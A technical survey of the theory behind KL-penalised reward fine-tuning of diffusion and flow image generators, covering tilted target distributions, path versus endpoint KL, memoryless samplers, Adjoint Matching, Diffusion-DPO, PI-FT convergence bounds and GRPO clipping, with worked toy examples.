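A toy generator starts from one of two equally likely seeds, A and B, and makes images of type 1 or type 2. Seed A leads to type 2 with probability 0.1, and seed B with probability 0.9. The reward is log 9 ≈ 2.20 for type 2 and zero for type 1, and β = 1, so exp(r/β) is 9 for type 2 and 1 for type 1. The value of seed A is log(0.9 + 0.1 × 9) = log 1.8 ≈ 0.59, and that of seed B is log(0.1 + 0.9 × 9) = log 8.2 ≈ 2.10. The average rewards from the two seeds are lower, at 0.22 and 1.98, because the pretrained model has not been tuned to favour type 2.

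The recursion allows any distribution at each step, but the generator that Han and colleagues study can only shift the mean of a Gaussian, which lowers the best value it can achieve. Suppose a single step draws from N(0, 1), the next value function is −x²/2 and β = 1. The best distribution achieves −0.347, and the best shift of the mean achieves −0.5. For a step with variance 0.01, the values are −0.004975 and −0.005. The loss per step shrinks with the square of the step's variance, so it disappears as the steps become infinitely small.

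For the mean-shift problem, Han and colleagues prove that a unique, smooth optimal control exists. They assume that the reward is known, that the reward and the pretrained score have bounded slopes and curvatures, and that β exceeds σ_t² L at every step, where L bounds the curvature of the next value function. If that function is a quadratic that curves upwards, the tilt exists exactly when this condition holds, because otherwise exp(V/β) grows faster than the Gaussian decays. With a bounded reward, the tilt exists for every β, but the best shift may not be unique. For example, if two equally good kinds of image lie on opposite sides of x, a strong penalty keeps the mean in the middle, but a weak one leaves two best shifts, one to each side. The bound L grows with every step back towards noise, so the theorem may require a much larger β than developers use.

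### The same problem in continuous time

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*, let the steps become infinitely small. With time running from noise to image, their sampler is dx = (b + u) dt + g dw, where b is the pretrained model's systematic pull and u is the correction. The penalty becomes (β/2) ∫ E‖u‖²/g² dt, plus β times the KL divergence between the old and new starting distributions if tuning changes those too. (Their printed objective gives the starting term half this weight. Tang (2024), in *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control*, derives the full weight.) The optimal correction is

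u* = (g²/β) ∇V = g² ∇ log E_pre[ exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t = x ].

For the standard SDE sampler, this is g² times the difference between the score of a noised tilted distribution and the pretrained score. Uehara and colleagues warn against adding the gradient of the reward itself at every noise level. That gradient points in the right direction only at the noise-free end. Replacing V with the average future reward is a milder approximation, close to what guidance methods do, but Tang says its accuracy is unclear in general.

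Tang puts the control argument on a firmer footing. The value function should satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation

∂V/∂t + b · ∇V + (g²/2) ΔV + (g²/2β) ‖∇V‖² = 0, with V = r at the end,

where Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives. The substitution W = exp(V/β) cancels the squared term, and the solution of the remaining linear equation is the average over pretrained paths given above. Tang's theorem is a verification theorem. If a smooth solution exists, does not grow too fast and yields an admissible control, then it is the value function. Tang leaves the existence of such a solution to other work.

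A second result of Tang's covers imperfect controls. If the mean squared error of the learned control is at most η² at every time, then the total variation distance from the tilted distribution is at most

(η/2) · √(∫ dt/g²) + √(½ KL(ν* || ν̃)),

where ν* and ν̃ are the optimal and the learned starting distributions. (The paper prints the two in the opposite order, but the proof needs this one.) The average behind η² runs over the paths of the optimal generator, which nobody can sample before solving the problem. As with the convergence theorems for tilted distributions, a small error on the pretrained model's paths is not enough.

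### Path KL is never smaller than endpoint KL

The sum of the step costs is the KL divergence between whole denoising paths, or path KL. The tilted distribution is optimal for a penalty on final images alone, the endpoint KL. *PRDP* (2024), which presents a tuning method based on differences in reward, proves the relation between the two with the chain rule. Split the probability of a path into the probability of its final image and the probability of the route, given that image. The log ratio splits into two terms in the same way, and averaging over the tuned model's paths gives

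path KL = endpoint KL + E_{x_0}[ KL(tuned routes to x_0 || pretrained routes to x_0) ].

The last term is at least zero, so the path KL is at least as large as the endpoint KL. The two are equal only when tuning does not change the distribution of paths that lead to each final image.

A limit on path KL therefore also limits drift, but it can penalise changes that don't affect the distribution of images. Suppose tuning swaps the roles of the two seeds in the toy generator, so that A leads to type 2 with probability 0.9 and B does so with probability 0.1. The images have the same distribution as before, so the endpoint KL is zero, but the path KL is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9 = 1.76.

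The penalty also gives a bound on drift that holds for any generator, optimal or not. If the tuned model's reward minus its penalty is at least the pretrained model's reward, then

KL ≤ (average reward after tuning − average reward before) / β.

This bound applies to the path KL when training penalises the path KL, and it can use the learned reward, which developers can measure. In the earlier example of dull, good and striking images at β = 1, the bound is 0.51 and the true KL divergence is 0.33. Tang gives a different bound for nonnegative rewards, showing that the total variation distance between the tilted distribution and p_pre is at most ½ √(E_pre[exp(2r/β)]). The exponential is at least 1, so this bound never falls below 0.5, even when the reward is zero everywhere and the tilt changes nothing. In the same example it is 1.18, which is no restriction because total variation distance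 never exceeds 1.

The bound on KL divides by β, so it is very loose when β is small. In its small-scale training, *PRDP* set the penalty weight to 0.00003. Its published code averages the log ratios over 50 steps, so the weight on the summed path KL is at most 0.0000006. At that weight, the bound would allow a path KL of more than 80,000 for a reward gain of 0.05.

### A fixed starting distribution biases the optimum

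Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed that the path penalty can also change the optimum. If tuning cannot alter the starting noise, the optimum tilts the outcomes of each seed separately. In the toy generator, seed A's probability of type 2 rises from 0.1 to 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, and seed B's from 0.9 to 8.1/8.2 = 0.988. The seeds remain equally likely, so type 2 has probability 0.744 overall, compared with 0.5 × 9/(0.5 × 9 + 0.5) = 0.90 under the tilted distribution.

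The shortfall follows from normalising each seed's outcomes by that seed's own constant, exp(V_T/β). Averaging over the starting noise x_T gives the distribution of final images at the path-KL optimum:

p(x_0) = p_pre(x_0) · exp(r(x_0)/β) · E_pre[ exp(−V_T(x_T)/β) | x_0 ].

The last factor, the initial-value bias, is small for images that usually come from high-value seeds, so these images get less of a boost than their reward warrants. In the regret formula, the bias appears as a failure to reach the target. Here KL(p || q) is 0.099, and better optimisation of the same objective cannot remove this gap.

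The bias depends on how much the seed reveals about the image. In each row below, the pretrained model makes both types equally often, and the tilted distribution gives type 2 a probability of 0.90.

| Type 2 from seed A | Type 2 from seed B | Type 2 at the path-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.900 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.874 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.744 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.541 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |

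The last row is for a deterministic sampler, which produces only one image from each seed. Tilting has no effect when a seed has only one possible outcome. Any change to the sampler's path makes the path KL infinite, so the path-KL optimum is the pretrained model itself, whatever the reward.

*PRDP* derives the tilted distribution as the optimum of the path-penalised objective. The proof lets the probability of the whole path vary freely, including the starting noise, but the paper's definition of the sampler fixes the distribution of that noise. The result holds only if that distribution may change or the starting noise does not affect the final image.

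### Memoryless samplers

Making the final image independent of the starting noise would remove the bias, as the first row of the table suggests. Every seed then has the same value, so the bias factor is constant and the path-KL optimum is the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a sampler memoryless and work out how much noise it needs.

Let time τ run from 0 (noise) to 1 (image), and let the noised image be a(τ) times the clean image plus b(τ) times Gaussian noise, with a(0) = 0 and b(1) = 0. Write a′ and b′ for the rates of change. The samplers that reproduce these noised distributions have the form

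dx = [ (a′/a) x + (σ²/2 + η) · s(x, τ) ] dτ + σ dw, with η = b(b a′/a − b′),

for any noise strength σ(τ). The memoryless schedule is σ² = 2η. With this choice, the sampler is the exact reversal of a noising process that shrinks the clean image by the factor a(τ). Since a(0) = 0, nothing of the image remains at the starting end, and the two ends are independent.

DDPM is memoryless in the continuous-time limit, so tuning methods that use its sampler largely avoid the bias. DDIM and flow matching usually add no noise during sampling and are far from memoryless. For a flow with a = τ and b = 1 − τ, the memoryless schedule is σ² = 2(1 − τ)/τ, which is 98 at τ = 0.02, 2 at the midpoint and 0.04 at τ = 0.98. The sampler therefore scrambles its starting noise early and adds little noise near the end.

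Other schedules are memoryless too. By the paper's criterion, halving the variance to σ² = η also removes this flow's dependence on its starting point, only more slowly. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that σ² = 2η is the only choice that lets people switch to another sampler after tuning. With this schedule, the optimally tuned network is the score of the noised tilted distribution at every noise level. SDE and ODE samplers can disagree after tuning when this condition fails. At the exact optimum, a developer could therefore tune with the noisy sampler, generate with the deterministic one and still get the tilted distribution. The proof assumes a perfect pretrained model and infinitely small steps, and it does not address whether training reaches that optimum.

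### Other ways round the bias

Uehara and colleagues instead tune the starting noise as well. The best starting distribution multiplies the probability of each seed by exp(V_T/β) and normalises. In the toy generator, these factors are 1.8 for seed A and 8.2 for seed B, so the seeds get probabilities 0.18 and 0.82. Type 2 then has probability 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as it should. They also prove that this optimum leaves the distribution of routes to each final image unchanged, so path KL and endpoint KL are equal (both are 0.368 in the example).

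Their method, ELEGANT, requires extra training. It fits the value of each starting point, trains a second diffusion model to produce the new starting noise, and then trains the correction. When β is small, the exponential makes the first fit unstable, so they recommend predicting the plain reward from the starting noise instead. This shortcut is exact if the spread of rewards has the same shape for every starting point. The shapes differ in the toy generator, where the shortcut gives type 2 a probability of 0.916.

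In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (May 2026), Guo, Sheng and colleagues add a correction u to the velocity of a deterministic flow and penalise an increasing function of the length of u, such as ‖u‖² or ‖u‖⁴. They acknowledge that the result is not the tilted distribution. Giving up the tilt lets them avoid the very large early noise of the memoryless schedule and apply the correction only in the last few steps. Restricting the correction in this way cut the time per update on the image generator FLUX.2-Klein from 345 to 32 seconds.

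Without noise during sampling, the squared length of u is no longer a KL divergence. Penalizing it limits how far each image moves, much as a Wasserstein penalty does, and can leave the images less diverse than the tilted distribution. For example, suppose a flow leaves its N(0, 1) starting noise unchanged, the reward is −x²/2 and the penalty is ½∫u² dτ. The best correction halves every x, which reduces the variance to 0.25, while the tilted distribution at β = 1 has variance 0.5.

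*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025) uses rejection sampling to target the endpoint objective directly. The method generates images with the pretrained model and accepts each with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. The accepted images follow the tilted distribution exactly. The method doesn't use the routes or require computing the probability of a final image. But the acceptance rate falls quickly as β decreases. In the example of dull, good and striking images, it is one in 15 at β = 1 and one in 72 at β = 0.5.

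For this reason practitioners often keep the best of M images. Anil and colleagues show that this also gives the optimum of a KL-penalised objective, but with a reshaped reward. If F(r) is the fraction of pretrained images with reward below r, the reshaped reward is proportional to (M − 1) log F(r), so it depends only on an image's rank. The drift of the selected images is therefore known in advance. When rewards have no ties, their KL divergence from the pretrained distribution is log M − (M − 1)/M, which is 0.64 for the best of four, however poor the reward model is.

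These guarantees cover the accepted images. Anil and colleagues then train a network on those images with the ordinary denoising loss, and this training introduces its own error. However, the loss measures the score error averaged over noised images from the accepted set, which is the average that a convergence theorem for the tuned model requires.

They also propose a partial version, which accepts partly denoised images according to their final reward, trains only the noisier steps and finishes with the pretrained sampler. This makes learning easier but weakens the tilt. If the toy generator used it to reweight only the seeds, type 2 would have probability 0.18 × 0.1 + 0.82 × 0.9 = 0.756. How well early states predict the reward matters here as well. In their molecule experiment, the average variance of the reward given the current state was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through and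 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. The starting noise was a poor predictor of the reward, so a large initial-value bias seems unlikely in that model.

### Penalties other than KL

Tang extends the theory to f-divergences, D_f(p, p_pre) = E_pre[f(p/p_pre)], where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL divergence is the case f(z) = z log z. Under suitable conditions on f, the optimum is

p(x) = p_pre(x) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(x) − λ)/β ),

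with the number λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For KL, λ becomes a constant factor that normalisation removes. For other divergences it stays inside the function, which makes the optimum hard to sample.

The choice f(z) = −log z gives the forward KL, KL(p_pre || p), which becomes infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to anything the pretrained model can generate. Its optimum is p_pre · β/(λ − r), where λ exceeds the largest reward by at most β. Every kind of image therefore keeps at least a fraction β/(R + β) of its pretrained frequency, where R is the range of the reward. The ordinary tilt guarantees only a fraction exp(−R/β). For R = 3 and β = 0.1, the guaranteed fractions are about 0.03 for the forward KL and 10⁻¹³ for the ordinary tilt.

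The forward-KL optimum can move further from the original model than the ordinary tilt does, even though its floor is better. In the example of dull, good and striking images at β = 1, it gives them probabilities of 0.298, 0.045 and 0.657. Striking images are then more than four times as common as under the ordinary tilt, and good images are rarer than before tuning.

These penalties are hard to carry over to denoising paths because a general f-divergence has no chain rule and doesn't split into step costs. Tang drops λ, weights images by (f′)⁻¹(r/β) and normalises afterwards, then uses the logarithm of this weight as the reward in the usual KL-penalised control problem. One weakness is that, except in the KL case, the weights depend on the constant that pairwise comparisons cannot determine. Another is that where the inverse of f′ is undefined, Tang uses the inverse of −f′, which reverses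 the preference. For the forward KL, this weights images by 1/r. With rewards of 1, 2 and 4 for the three kinds, the share of striking images would fall from 0.01 to 0.003.

### What a KL bound says about images

An endpoint KL bound limits how much more common any visible property can become. If a flaw has probability a before tuning and b after, then

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ KL,

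because sorting images into flawed and sound cannot increase a KL divergence. The limit is weaker than it sounds. A KL of 0.82 allows a flaw to spread from 1% of images to 31%. Yet the same 0.82 can correspond to a change that nobody would see. If the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion code were independent Gaussians, shifting each by a hundredth of its standard deviation would produce it. KL divergence measures how easily a statistician could tell the two generators apart, which has no fixed relation to how different the images look.

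A large bound on KL excludes very little. A generator that makes only images from the pretrained model's rarest 1% has a KL of about 4.6. Uehara and colleagues report path KLs between 32 and 709 in their protein and DNA experiments. The endpoint KLs may be much smaller, but a bound of 32 by itself would allow the tuned generator to produce only an output that had a probability of one in 79 trillion under the pretrained model.

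The usual KL penalty only partly protects diversity. It averages over the images the tuned model makes, so images it stops making barely count. If the model drops a subject that appeared in 5% of images and keeps everything else in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.05. The penalty is also averaged over prompts. If the outputs for 1% of prompts collapse, with a KL of 30, and the rest do not change, the average is 0.3, which would look like mild tuning.

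## Proofs that training reaches the optimum

Two kinds of theorem address the failure to reach the target, measured by the term β KL(p̂ || q) in the regret formula. An optimality theorem shows that any generator that fully minimises a certain loss is optimal. A convergence theorem shows that a particular algorithm approaches the optimum, and usually gives a rate. Most tuning methods with any theory have an optimality theorem, but this does not guarantee that training reaches the optimum.

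### Predicting differences in reward

*PRDP* has a simple optimality theorem. Let ℓ be the log ratio of a denoising path's probability under the tuned and the pretrained model. At the optimum of the path-penalised objective, if the whole path distribution can vary freely, ℓ = r(x_0)/β − log Z. The constant Z is unknown, but it cancels between two paths a and b for the same prompt. *PRDP* therefore trains the generator to minimise

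E[ ( ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) − (r(a) − r(b))/β )² ].

This loss is zero exactly when the generator is optimal. If it is zero, ℓ − r/β takes the same value on every path, and that value must be −log Z because probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem covers only generators with zero loss, and there may be none. In the toy generator with seeds A and B, for example, no choice of probabilities makes the loss zero if tuning cannot change how often each seed occurs. With pairs drawn from the pretrained model, the lowest possible loss is 0.38, where seed A leads to type 2 with probability 0.857 and seed B with probability 0.985. Type 2 then makes up 92% of images, compared with 90% under the tilted distribution and 74% at the path-KL optimum, the two distributions that theory recommends.

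Minimising the loss is a separate problem. In *PRDP*'s experiments, training directly on the loss soon turned pictures of a deer into noise. *PRDP* stabilised training by clipping each step's log ratio to a small interval around its value under the previous version of the model. However, the clipped loss is generally above zero at the optimum until the previous version is itself close to the optimum.

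### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from language models, skips the reward model. It solves the tilted distribution's formula for the reward and substitutes the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

P(people prefer x to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[ log(p(x)/p_pre(x)) − log(p(y)/p_pre(y)) ])).

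Developers then fit p directly to the annotators' choices. If those choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data contain enough pairs of every kind, the best fit is p_pre tilted by the true reward.

Since the probability of a diffusion model's final image is out of reach, Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, use log ratios of denoising steps instead. Their method, Diffusion-DPO, needs two approximations:

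- It moves an average from inside the loss to outside, which can only raise the loss. If the term inside is +2 or −2 with equal probability, the loss at the average is 0.69, but the average loss is 1.13.
- It makes the partly denoised images by adding noise to the annotated image, when the derivation calls for the tuned model's own paths to that image.

The noising approximation is exact at the ideal target, a memoryless sampler whose network is the score of the noised tilted distribution, but it need not be exact during training. The averaging step leaves a gap even at the target, because Diffusion-DPO samples one denoising step at a time and the log ratio varies from step to step. The optimality theorem for DPO therefore does not carry over to the loss that Diffusion-DPO minimises. That loss falls when the network's noise predictions improve more on the preferred image than on the rejected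 one. It also falls when both predictions get worse, as long as the prediction for the rejected image worsens more.

D3PO (2023) applies the DPO formula to single denoising steps, whose Gaussian densities are known. Each step has its own normalising constant, which depends on the noisy image where the step begins. The constants cancel when the two steps being compared begin from the same image, but two paths usually differ after the first step. D3PO also assumes that if people prefer one finished image, every step towards that image was better than the matching step towards the other. This is hard to accept literally, because a path can include a poor step and still produce the preferred image.

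### The single critical point of Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues turn the control problem into a regression. Write the sampler as dx = (b + σu) dτ + σ dw, where b is the pretrained model's systematic pull and u is the correction to be learned. Each round of Adjoint Matching generates paths with the current model and computes the gradient of r/β at each finished image. It then carries this gradient back along the path, using only the derivatives of b:

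da/dτ = −(∇b)ᵀ a, with a = ∇r/β at the finished image.

Finally, it trains u to match σa at every point of the path. According to the theorem, the optimal control is this procedure's only critical point over all possible functions u.

This is because the derivatives of u cancel. At a critical point, u equals σ times the average of a over the paths that the model produces. Differentiating the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for the value function V gives the same equation for ∇V/β. Han and colleagues derive the discrete version, in which the gradient of the optimal value function involves the derivative of the pretrained score but not the derivative of the tuned score.

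In a two-step example, each step adds noise of variance 1 to a number, the reward is −x²/2 for the final number x, and β = 1. Starting from y, the best generator sets the mean of the first step to 2y/3 and the mean of the second step to half the current number. Adjoint Matching finds the same answer. The reward's gradient is −x, and it is unchanged when carried back through the steps because the pretrained derivatives are 1. If the first step has mean m, the final number averages m/2, so m = y − m/2, which gives m = 2y/3.

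If there is only one critical point, training can't settle at a suboptimal point, but it can still oscillate forever. Suppose a single pretrained step has mean 1 and variance 1, with the same reward. If each round fits its regression perfectly, the mean moves from m to 1 − m/β. At β = 1, the mean alternates between 1 and 0 forever, although the optimum is 0.5. Small gradient steps would damp the oscillation, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't provide a step size or a convergence rate.

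### One loss for many methods

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many apparently different methods minimise the same kind of loss:

E[ C₁ ( ‖s_θ − (s_pre + Ψ)‖² + C₂ ‖s_θ − s_prev‖² ) ].

Here s_pre is the pretrained score, s_prev is the score before the current round of updates, and Ψ is an estimate of the best correction, ∇V/β. The weights C₁ and C₂ depend on the noise level. Lee and colleagues count DDPO, DPOK, *Flow-GRPO* and DanceGRPO (another GRPO method for image generators) as instances, along with Adjoint Matching and several methods that differentiate the reward directly. DiffusionNFT, a newer method that weights its training samples by reward, is closely related but does not fit exactly.

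The methods differ mainly in how they estimate Ψ. Gradient-based estimates often evaluate the reward at a predicted clean image, which introduces a large bias when the current image is mostly noise. Black-box methods multiply the reward by the noise the sampler drew. According to Lee and colleagues, this estimate is unbiased, but its variance becomes very high near the finished image.

Reward times noise is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the *expected reward* under the current generator, but the optimal correction needs the gradient of the *value function*, which also subtracts the penalties still to come. In the two-step example, the expected reward after the first step is −x²/8 plus a constant, so regression on its gradient settles where m = y − m/4, at 0.8y, while the optimum is 0.667y. The regression omits the term for how a larger correction in the first step reduces the penalty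 in the second, and DPOK drops the same term from its gradient.

A shared loss therefore does not guarantee a shared optimum. Lee and colleagues rely on earlier theory for convergence rather than proving it.

### A convergence theorem with a rate

Han and colleagues posted their paper on the algorithm policy iteration for fine-tuning (PI-FT) in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. They believe it is the first work on tuning diffusion models "that presents a convergence guarantee". The guarantee applies to the control problem with a penalty β_t at each step.

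PI-FT begins with the last denoising step, where the value function is the reward, and works back towards pure noise. At each step it must choose the mean μ of the next image. Let μ_pre be the pretrained mean, V the value function one level closer to the finished image, and z standard Gaussian noise. The mean should maximise

E[V(μ + σ_t z)] − (β_t / 2σ_t²) ‖μ − μ_pre‖².

The first term cannot curve upwards by more than L, the bound on the curvature of V, while the penalty curves downwards by β_t/σ_t². The condition for a unique optimal control, β_t > σ_t² L, therefore makes the sum strongly concave. Setting its gradient to zero gives an equation with μ on both sides, which PI-FT solves by repeated substitution:

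μ_new = μ_pre + (σ_t²/β_t) · E[∇V(μ_old + σ_t z)].

Han and colleagues write this update in terms of the score. Each substitution multiplies the distance from the optimum by at most σ_t² L/β_t. After a fixed number of substitutions, PI-FT computes the value function of the resulting generator and moves to the next noisier step.

The earlier example with μ_pre = 1, variance 1 and V = −x²/2 has L = 1:

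| β | First values of μ | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, −1, 3, −5 | 0.333 |

In this example, the objective is concave for every β, so the optimum always exists. The requirement that β be above 1 comes only from the algorithm, which would also converge for smaller β if it moved only part of the way at each substitution.

The full theorem fixes a number λ between 0 and 1 and requires σ_t² L̄/β_t ≤ 1 − λ at every step, where L̄ bounds the curvature of any value function PI-FT can produce. With M substitutions per step, the error in the score is then of order (1 − λ)^M, a linear rate, which means each substitution cuts the error by a constant factor. The path KL between PI-FT's generator and the best one depends on the squared error, so it shrinks like (1 − λ)^(2M).

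The constants can be large because errors in one value function spread to all the noisier steps. With λ = 0.5 and 50 denoising steps, the bound can multiply an error by 2^48, and compensating for this would take about 48 extra substitutions per step. The best generator in this theorem is the best among those with Gaussian steps and fixed starting noise, so the KL divergence from the tilted distribution need not go to zero.

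### Keeping the value functions smooth

Han and colleagues prove that everything stays smooth throughout training, which earlier convergence arguments often assumed. They assume smoothness only of the reward and the pretrained score. The substitution shrinks any irregularity inherited from the previous iteration by the factor 1 − λ, which keeps the slope of each new score below the same limit at every iteration.

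The noise in the sampler helps as well. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes a function differentiable, and integration by parts gives

E[∇²V(μ + σ_t z)] = E[∇V(μ + σ_t z) zᵀ] / σ_t.

The right-hand side contains only first derivatives of V, so the proof can bound the second derivatives without first assuming that they exist. But the resulting bounds contain the average length of z divided by σ_t, which is about √d/σ_t. A Stable Diffusion code has 16,384 numbers, so √d is 128.

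Stopping the iteration early adds a term to the gradient of the value function. This term depends on the difference between successive substitutions, which shrinks geometrically. The bounds on scores and value functions therefore support each other at every level, and induction from the finished image back to noise completes the proof.

### Does the condition on β allow useful drift?

The theorem requires

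β_t ≥ σ_t² L̄ / (1 − λ).

The guarantee depends on L̄, a curvature bound that Han and colleagues define by a recursion. Each step towards noise multiplies the bound by at least 1/(α_t λ) and adds further terms. On the DDPM schedule, these factors alone make the bound more than 10,000 times the reward's own curvature by the first denoising step. The true curvature can shrink at every step towards noise, as it does when the data are standard Gaussian and the reward is −x²/2.

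One of the added terms contains the factor √d/σ_t, which leads to an explicit limit on drift. The best shift at a step is at most σ_t²/β_t times the largest slope of the next value function. The recursion makes the required β_t grow in proportion to that same slope, so the scale of the reward cancels. If λ is the same throughout and each step adds no more noise than the one before it, the path KL at each step except the last is at most

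(λ/(1 − λ))² / (18d).

With d = 16,384 and 50 steps, the first 49 steps have these limits:

| λ | Error factor per substitution | Smallest β_t, as a multiple of σ_t² L̄ | Limit on path KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 500 | 41 |

A moderate λ therefore allows almost no drift. A λ close to 1 allows more, but β_t must then be hundreds of times larger than the curvature alone would require. The theorem covers substantial drift only when the value functions are nearly linear over the relevant distances. This condition holds for linear rewards and Gaussian data, but it seems unlikely to hold for a generator that can produce many kinds of image.

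The condition is sufficient but may be far from necessary, so PI-FT might well converge at much smaller β. But developers who want a visible change in their images can't rely on the theorem without checking the condition, and nobody knows the constants for a real reward model and image generator.

The theorem also requires a smooth reward, which excludes a pass-or-fail check that a picture contains four wolves. It assumes the reward is known, and Han and colleagues leave unknown rewards to future work. PI-FT updates the score exactly at every possible noisy image, and each update averages the exact gradient of a value function over all possible noise. No computer can do this for functions of 16,384 variables.

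### The tests and the version with parameters

In their tests, Han and colleagues replaced the exact updates with gradient steps on a small set of added weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used ImageReward as the reward and tuned on four prompts, including "Four wolves in the park". Each of the 1,000 gradient steps used 10 paths of 50 transitions. With β fixed at 0.01, the models tuned with PI-FT had higher average ImageReward scores than the pretrained model and DPOK on all four prompts. DPOK had a similar computing budget but a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for PI-FT, so its lower scores may not be due to the algorithm alone.

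A second test varied β on the wolves prompt. At β values of 0.1 and 1.0, the KL divergence stayed much lower than at 0.01, but the reward improved little. Smaller β gave higher rewards and more accurate numbers of wolves. The gradient norm fell towards zero at all three values, roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Han and colleagues interpret this as linear convergence to the global optimum, but a vanishing gradient shows only that training approached a stationary point. They also do not check whether any of these values of β meets the theorem's condition.

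The paper also outlines an extension to scores of the form K_t φ(x), where φ is a fixed list of features and K_t is a learned matrix. It assumes some choice of K_t gives the optimal control exactly. At the last denoising step, strong concavity leaves only one stationary point. With that step at its optimum, the same argument applies one step earlier, and so on back to pure noise. If the features are varied enough, the optimum is therefore the only stationary point of the whole objective.

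Han and colleagues call their argument a "roadmap" and their linear convergence rate a conjecture. One line of the argument needs repair because it treats the gradient for K_t as independent of the matrices at noisier steps, although those matrices determine which partly denoised images reach step t. The repair looks feasible because the same K_t is optimal for every distribution of incoming images, but it would require the features to vary enough under all the distributions that training passes through. Even a complete proof would cover only a linear model with fixed features. In an image generator, the features change during training, and the objective is no longer strongly concave in the weights.

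### What is proved for policy gradients

In its simplest form, with fresh samples for every update and no clipping, DDPO's gradient estimate is correct on average. By standard theory, stochastic gradient ascent on a smooth objective then approaches a stationary point if the gradient noise is bounded and the step sizes are chosen suitably. For a neural network, that point may be far from optimal.

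In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) derive the exact policy gradient for the penalised objective. It weights each step by a value that includes future penalties, which restores the term that DPOK drops. In the two-step example, its stationary point is the correct 2y/3. They also give a clipped version for practical use, but they give no convergence rate for either the exact gradient or the clipped version.

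Their main theorem about losses is an optimality theorem for the ordinary denoising loss on images from the pretrained model, with each image weighted by exp(r/β). The minimiser is the score of the noised tilted distribution, because weighting the images this way has the same effect as drawing them from the tilted distribution. However, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. In the example of dull, good and striking images at β = 0.5, 10,000 images from the pretrained model are equivalent to only about 190 equally weighted ones.

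The experiments depart from the theorem by drawing new images from the *current* model every two iterations. If each round fitted its weighted loss perfectly, the second round would tilt a distribution that the first had already tilted, and k rounds would give p_pre · exp(kr/β). Two rounds at β = 1 would be equivalent to one at β = 0.5, and many rounds would approach pure reward maximisation. Real training takes only two gradient steps per batch, so the model changes more slowly, but β no longer determines the final distribution. The experiments also use a polynomial weight instead of the exponential. At the published settings, an image that scores 0.01 above the baseline gets about 440 million times the weight of an image at the baseline.

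DiffusionNFT also has an optimality theorem, which identifies the velocity field that minimises one round's loss, given unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. This velocity field is a step in an improving direction from the previous model, but the theorem does not establish where repeated rounds lead.

### Clipping and the GRPO methods

GRPO methods reuse each batch of images for several updates, so they need to correct for changes in the model since the images were sampled. Let ρ be the ratio of a sampled step's probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, and let A be the image's advantage, which is its reward relative to its group. Training maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A, as *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) sets out. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ outside the interval [1 − ε, 1 + ε].

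*Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) proves that, between the clipping limits, the gradient equals that of a weighted squared error when the sampled states and advantages are held fixed. The update moves the mean of each step towards samples with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one. Convergence theory for least squares is hard to apply here, because negative weights make the error non-convex and the samples and advantages change as the model changes.

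A policy-improvement bound from reinforcement learning theory limits how far the true objective can differ from a local approximation, provided that the old and new policies are close in total variation at every state. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) points out that clipping ρ, the probability ratio between the new and old policies, does not enforce this closeness. The average of |ρ − 1| over samples from the old model is twice the total variation distance, but clipping acts on each noisy sample separately.

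A Gaussian calculation shows how noisy that is. If the KL divergence between the old and new versions of a step is κ, then log ρ is normal with mean −κ and variance 2κ. At κ = 0.02, the two distributions are only 0.08 apart in total variation, yet with ε = 0.2 about 31% of samples fall outside the clipping interval. Whether an update counts therefore depends heavily on the random noise in its sample. *λ-Controlled GRPO* sets an explicit budget for this instability.

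Larger changes cause a different failure. At κ = 50, the mean of log ρ is five standard deviations below zero, so ρ almost never exceeds 1 unless the change happens to match the sampled noise. In a 16,384-number code, shifting each number by about 8% of the step's noise is enough to reach κ = 50. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in real training. With *Flow-GRPO*, the proportion of ratios clipped above 1 + ε stayed at zero, while many ratios fell below 1 − ε at the final denoising step only. Clipping therefore never limited the updates that made well-scored samples more likely, which *GRPO-Guard* links to severe over-optimisation. A proof that assumes clipping works on both sides would not describe these runs.

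Dividing by the group's standard deviation can greatly change the relative strength of the KL penalty when the reward is pass-or-fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the generator passes with probability p. In a large group, the division multiplies the gradient of p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), so training follows the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. This factor is about 10 when p = 0.01 and 2 when p = 0.5, so a fixed KL weight is about five times weaker, relative to the reward, on the prompt with the lower pass rate. The objective is still well defined for each prompt, but its optimum is not the tilt with the β that the developer chose.

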